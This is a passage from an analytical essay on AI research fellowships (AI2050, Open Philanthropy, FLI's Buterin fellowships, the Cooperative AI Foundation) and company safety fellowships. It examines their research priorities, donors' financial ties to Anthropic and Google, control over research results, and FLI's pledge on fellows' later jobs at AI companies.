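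Twelve of the 28 projects can be roughly classified from the universities' descriptions, though this is again a matter of interpretation. Five of the twelve, including Abdelnabi's and Andriushchenko's, are mainly about safety or reliability. In a third, Francis Bach, a Senior Fellow in France, will develop an external audit of AI systems to judge when the evidence justifies an action and when a system should defer. In the other two, according to Kohlhaas, Andrea Bajcsy wants robots to predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help, and Daniel Fried is looking for ways for AI agents to verify one another's commitments and for people to follow the process. Fried's project would suit CAIF at least as well as Abdelnabi's would.

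Another five, including Maddison, aim mainly to improve AI or science. Akari Asai is developing agents that use scientific literature and laboratory tools, and Bernhard Schölkopf is working on models that learn cause and effect by acting and experimenting. According to Moore and Halpern, Sendhil Mullainathan will turn patterns that AI detects into theories that scientists can test, while Alex Damian studies effective ways to train models. The remaining two of the twelve, Perdomo and Danks, have projects that are mainly about society.

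Most of these project descriptions come from computer science departments and a European machine learning network, so the count probably understates the share of social science and philosophy. It is also a poor measure of how much of the research addresses catastrophic risk. Of the five safety projects, only Andriushchenko's has risk assessment as its main subject. The others could matter a great deal for very capable systems, but they would be worth doing even if AI never became dangerous on a large scale.

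### The argument over breadth

Both of AI2050's chairs treat catastrophic risk as only one of the programme's concerns. Eric Schmidt said in a 2025 TED interview that AI was "underhyped", which could be a reason for a funder to seek either faster progress or stronger precautions. In his statement on the 2026 fellows, he wanted researchers to "confront risks before they become crises" and hoped that AI would become a force for scientific discovery. In his list, Manyika includes catastrophic risks among the problems people must deal with before AI can be hugely beneficial, but he does not give them priority over the others.

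The best argument for this approach is that it can bring established scientists to safety questions they would otherwise leave to specialists. A researcher does not have to believe in a serious chance of extinction to accept funding for auditing AI agents. Nor does an AI2050 award mark the recipient as part of a particular movement, as a fellowship in "existential safety" might. If catastrophic risk turns out to depend on ordinary technical weaknesses, such as poor monitoring or misplaced trust between systems, it would be valuable to have many capable people working on them, whatever their motives.

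There is little evidence for this effect. Some of AI2050's best-known safety researchers, including Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Adam Gleave, were working on safety before they became fellows, so the program didn't need to draw them to the subject. Bach and Fried are more promising examples, but their awards are only a few months old and they might have taken up the same questions with other funding. A comparison of fellows' publications before and after their awards, along with those of similar researchers who received no award, would settle the matter.

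Critics of AI2050's breadth can argue that the money might have been better spent elsewhere. Four of the six 2026 Senior Fellows are among the twelve researchers counted above, and of those four, only Bach has a project that is mainly about safety. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within decades will find it hard to justify spending as much on any of the other three projects. Leech and colleagues strengthen this objection by saying that problems 1 and 4 already attract most of the effort.

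They also complain that capabilities research uses up the time available for preparation, but this objection has little force against a programme as small as AI2050. They put private investment in AI worldwide at about $96 billion in 2023. The entire 2026 cohort will receive at most $16 million over three years, less than 0.02% of that one year's investment. AI2050's preference for hard-to-fund projects also makes its fellows less likely to duplicate what companies are doing. Its capabilities awards may be a poor use of money for someone worried about catastrophe, but they can hardly speed up AI much.

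Schmidt Sciences can also answer its critics by pointing to its programmes outside AI2050. In February 2025, it announced $10 million for AI safety research, nearly as much as the up to $12 million for AI2050's 2024 cohort. In a presentation at the US National Academies, Schmidt Sciences described a Trustworthy AI programme that studies the safety properties of systems built on large language models and develops practical ways to test them. It also listed interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, among the subjects it is exploring in 2026.

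This weakens the case against AI2050's breadth, because a donor with a dedicated safety programme can reasonably use another programme for other purposes. The two programmes also overlap. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Andriushchenko under Science of Trustworthy AI, so both have supported his work.

But the separate programme covers only part of what the critics care about. Tests of language models fall under problems 2 and 3. They do not directly address development races or the lack of verifiable treaties, which Manyika places in problem 8, and a well-tested model can still be dangerous if a government chooses to misuse it. The broad list may be an advantage for research on those political risks. AI2050 can fund a political scientist such as Jeffrey Ding, a fellow since 2023, whom a programme for testing language models would have little reason to consider.

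## Where the money comes from and what conditions it carries

In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million from a small group of investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI. Anthropic (2021) listed among the others Eric Schmidt; Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's work; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which had committed $15 million to CAIF earlier that month. All four nonprofit programmes therefore have a donor or founder who invested in Anthropic.

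Calling a fellowship "independent" can mean that its donor has nothing to gain from AI companies, that the fellow chooses the research question, that the sponsor can't own or withhold the results, or that the fellow can take any job afterwards. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another. FLI, for example, worries most about money from AI companies, but it also puts the heaviest condition on what its fellows do next.

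| Programme | Donor's or founder's link to AI companies | Who sets the research question | Condition on later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 | Schmidt invested in Anthropic; both co-chairs have worked at Google | Fellow, within the ten hard problems | None known |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Fellow, under a broad mandate | None known |
| Buterin fellowships | FLI co-founder Tallinn invested in Anthropic | Fellow, within FLI's definition of existential safety | Half of gross pay to charity after joining certain AI companies |
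| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Main funder invested in Anthropic | Fellow, within cooperative AI | None known |
| Company safety fellowships | The sponsor is an AI company | Fellow and company mentors, within the company's priorities | None known |

### What the donors stand to gain

In 2021 Anthropic described itself as a safety and research company and expected to focus on research for the time being, so an investor worried about AI could have seen the purchase as a way to support safety work. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put its value the next day at around $1.1 trillion. At that price a 0.1% stake is worth $1.1 billion, almost nine times what the Schmidts pledged to AI2050.

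These early investors' current stakes in the company are hard to determine. Anthropic projected in the filing for its share sale that Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). US rules require a company to list its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. But 5% of Anthropic is worth about $55 billion, so Schmidt could have kept every share he bought in 2021 without appearing on that list.

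Early shareholders also have little say over what Anthropic does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' own company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can appoint most of the board. A donor who kept a small holding would profit from Anthropic's success but could not direct the company.

Besides Anthropic, Schmidt has links to Google, which he ran from 2001 to 2011. James Manyika, his co-chair at AI2050, became a senior vice president there in 2022, the year the programme began. Google develops its own advanced models and is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Still, Manyika's list of hard problems includes competition between firms and races to develop AI, both awkward subjects for Google. If these interests affect AI2050 at all, they are more likely to influence who is nominated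 than what fellows may write, and outsiders have almost no way to check this because nominations are closed.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, giving up any personal profit from it, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, so any safety researchers it supports would benefit from the success of a company they may need to criticise.

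Open Philanthropy also had a family tie to Anthropic through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. These connections matter less for the fellowship than for Open Philanthropy's later work, because the first three classes of fellows were chosen before Anthropic existed and only the class of 2022 was certainly chosen after Moskovitz's investment.

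CAIF's funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, is now called Macroscopic Ventures. It also took part in the next funding round Anthropic announced. Its assets were around $200 million in July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, so its $15 million commitment to CAIF was a substantial share. The commitment was a fixed sum, so CAIF doesn't automatically gain when Anthropic does, though a richer Macroscopic could afford to give it more.

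The two organisations had other ties. Before it opened, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, as prospective trustees. But Macroscopic has a simpler reason to support the field. It aims to reduce existential risks from conflict, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists cooperative AI as one of the ways it does so.

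FLI's largest known gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin gave it Shiba Inu tokens that the cryptocurrency's developers had sent him as a marketing tactic. He expected FLI to get at most $10 million to $25 million for them, but it got about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. The money gave FLI a large fund that doesn't depend on how well any AI company does.

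Buterin has since distanced himself from FLI, objecting that it moved from research on a wide range of existential risks to cultural and political campaigning about AI. He also warns that well-funded lobbying can have authoritarian results, as Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying* reports. The fellowships still carry his name, but he has no obvious control over them. If he is right about the change of direction, it might help explain why FLI has paused the programme, though FLI has not said so.

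FLI's own link to Anthropic is through Tallinn, an early investor whose stake in the company made him a billionaire, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Yet in December 2026 he called for a halt to AI training and told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if AI escapes human control. The Next Web's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn tells the BBC AI training should pause* (2026) adds that he would let people keep using current models. Moskovitz has also said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

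A halt to training would probably cost Tallinn a great deal of money, so his investment doesn't dictate his opinions. The same may not be true of every donor, and a financial interest could affect smaller decisions without the donor noticing, such as whether to fund a critic of one company or of the whole industry.

Nonprofit funders may find it even harder to avoid Anthropic's money. The seven co-founders hold shares worth about $142 billion and have pledged to give 80% of them to philanthropic causes, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. At November's prices, that would be some $114 billion, roughly 900 times the AI2050 pledge. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to causes other than AI. But even a small part of it could make them the largest funders of research on whether Anthropic's products are safe.

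### Who controls the research and its results

The nonprofit programmes leave the choice of question largely to the fellow, and the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) published terms give it no right to own its fellows' results or approve papers before publication. Several FLI fellows have published work critical of methods AI companies rely on. FLI lists a 2023 paper by Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar and others on the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. For most fellows at universities, the university's rules determine who owns an invention unless the award agreement, which funders rarely publish, overrides them.

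Company PhD fellowships can be almost as free of conditions. Google places no intellectual property restrictions on its doctoral fellows unless they also intern there, in which case they accept the same terms as other interns. The student's supervisor and university have more influence over the thesis than the company does.

Company safety fellowships give the sponsor much more control. Anthropic's fellows work with its researchers on projects that fit the company's priorities. Anthropic wants them to produce public papers, and most of its first group did. Many of that group then joined the company full-time, so the programme also helps Anthropic assess and recruit staff.

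The arrangement helps research because mentors at an AI developer know which problems arise in training the most capable models, and few universities could match the developer's computing budget. Someone at the company could warn a doctoral student in the first week that a promising method fails on large models, which the student might otherwise spend a year finding out.

But fellows depend on the same people for supervision, computing and perhaps a permanent job, so a fellow who found a serious flaw in the sponsor's model might soften the conclusion without being asked. This risk is greater for research that judges the sponsor than for research that builds tools. A better way to detect hidden goals in a model is useful whoever paid for it, and other researchers can test it on models that anyone can download. An assessment of whether the sponsor's own model is safe enough to release would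 be much harder to trust.

Having several company sponsors doesn't fully solve this problem either. Google and Amazon have both funded doctoral students, and together they own about 28% of Anthropic. A researcher who took Google's money instead of Anthropic's would still have a sponsor that profits when Anthropic does well. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

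Researchers have documented how common industry funding is but have had more trouble showing its effects. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares these companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry, which funded research partly to improve its image and find sympathetic academics.

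The comparison plausibly explains how influence might work, but the funding figures don't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may support people who already agree with them, or the strongest researchers in a subject. The study covers four elite universities, three of which (MIT, Berkeley and Toronto) employ AI2050 fellows. A programme like AI2050 would have trouble finding enough fellows if it excluded every researcher with industry money.

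### FLI's pledge

Buterin fellows, both doctoral and postdoctoral, must agree to a condition set by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on later employment. If, within two years of finishing, they take a job at a company that is "racing to build AGI/ASI" and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation, they must donate half of their gross pay each month to a charity that both they and FLI accept. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) The donation includes half of any stock options or bonuses. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples of such companies, and the condition also covers jobs on their safety teams.

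Suppose a former fellow joins one of these companies on a salary of $300,000 a year, plus $200,000 in stock. The fellow would have to give away $150,000 in cash and $100,000 in stock each year, or $250,000 in total. That is more than the $210,000 a five-year doctoral fellowship provides over its full term in stipend and research funds, excluding tuition. In the United States, the fellow could usually deduct much of the donation from taxable income, so take-home pay would fall by less than the amount donated.

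The published clause gives no end date for the donations, so its literal meaning is that they continue for as long as the fellow keeps the job. FLI may have meant them to stop two years after the fellowship ends, but the two-year limit in the text applies only to when the fellow takes the job. The difference is large for someone who stays at the company for five years.

| Start of the job | Total donated if payments last as long as the job | Total donated if payments stop two years after the fellowship |
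|---|---|---|
| Straight after the fellowship | $1.25 million | $500,000 |
| One year after the fellowship | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| 25 months after the fellowship | Nothing | Nothing |

FLI doesn't say on its fellowship pages when it introduced the pledge. The current wording mentions xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, so the doctoral fellows of 2022 and probably those of 2023 accepted their awards before this wording existed. Probably no more than four of the fifteen doctoral fellows, all from the classes of 2024 and 2025, accepted awards under it. Few of them are likely to have finished their doctorates, so FLI has had little occasion to interpret or enforce the pledge.

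FLI also has to decide which companies qualify. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, but FLI evidently doesn't consider that a hard enough push. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities. An agreement between companies would not be binding law, so it probably wouldn't take OpenAI off the list. The clause isn't clear enough for a fellow to use when choosing between job offers.

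FLI wants to avoid financial conflicts of interest, and it also considers taking such a job "a net negative for humanity". There are some reasons for this view of safety teams. Good safety work can make a model easier to sell, and well-known safety researchers can reassure politicians who might otherwise regulate the company. Employees with valuable shares also have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. OpenAI has closed three safety teams since 2024, which suggests that a company can hire safety researchers but give them little lasting influence.

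The opposing argument is that these companies will go on building powerful AI whether or not FLI's fellows join them. An employee can test a model before its release, discover that it deceives its overseers and argue for a delay, while an outsider may learn about the problem only after millions of people are using the model. The pledge also applies to the people who care most about existential risk. If they stay away, the companies will probably fill the same jobs with people who care less.

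The two sides disagree mainly about whether a safety researcher does more to change a company's decisions or to speed it up. The answer probably depends on the job, though FLI's clause doesn't distinguish between safety jobs. Someone who can delay a release may do a lot of good, while someone who makes a chatbot more polite mostly improves the product.

The clause is also a poor remedy for conflicts of interest. A fellow who gives away half of $200,000 in stock keeps $100,000 and still gains if the company's shares rise. The clause covers only employment, so a fellow who bought Anthropic shares when the company listed would owe nothing. Some of FLI's founders would have failed a stricter test. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Victoria Krakovna, another co-founder, has worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

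The pledge makes more sense as a deterrent and as a way of choosing applicants. Students who hope to work at Anthropic will look for other funding, which leaves FLI with people who plan to stay in universities, nonprofits or government. FLI also loses some good applicants. Most of the drop in the size of FLI's doctoral classes had happened by 2023, so the pledge shouldn't be blamed for it.

### Fellows who joined AI companies

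Going by their papers and public profiles, at least seven of Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows have worked for a company that develops large AI models. Noam Brown and Collin Burns went to OpenAI, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin and Jesse Mu joined Anthropic, Clare Lyle went to Google DeepMind, and Aidan Gomez co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere. At least two of the fifteen Buterin doctoral fellows have also worked for such companies, Johannes Treutlein at Anthropic and Erik Jenner at Google DeepMind. Both were in the class of 2022, before FLI wrote its current pledge.

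The search was incomplete, so the true totals are probably higher. The counts leave out internships and part-time posts, and some of the more recent fellows are still students. They also don't show whether the fellowships led anyone to these companies, which recruit heavily from the same few universities.

The jobs were very different. Perez has worked on finding dangerous behaviour in language models, Burns studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and Brown worked on making OpenAI's models better at reasoning. Open Philanthropy had no rule against taking any of these jobs, but a Buterin fellow who signed the current pledge and moved straight into one of them at OpenAI or Anthropic would owe half of their pay.
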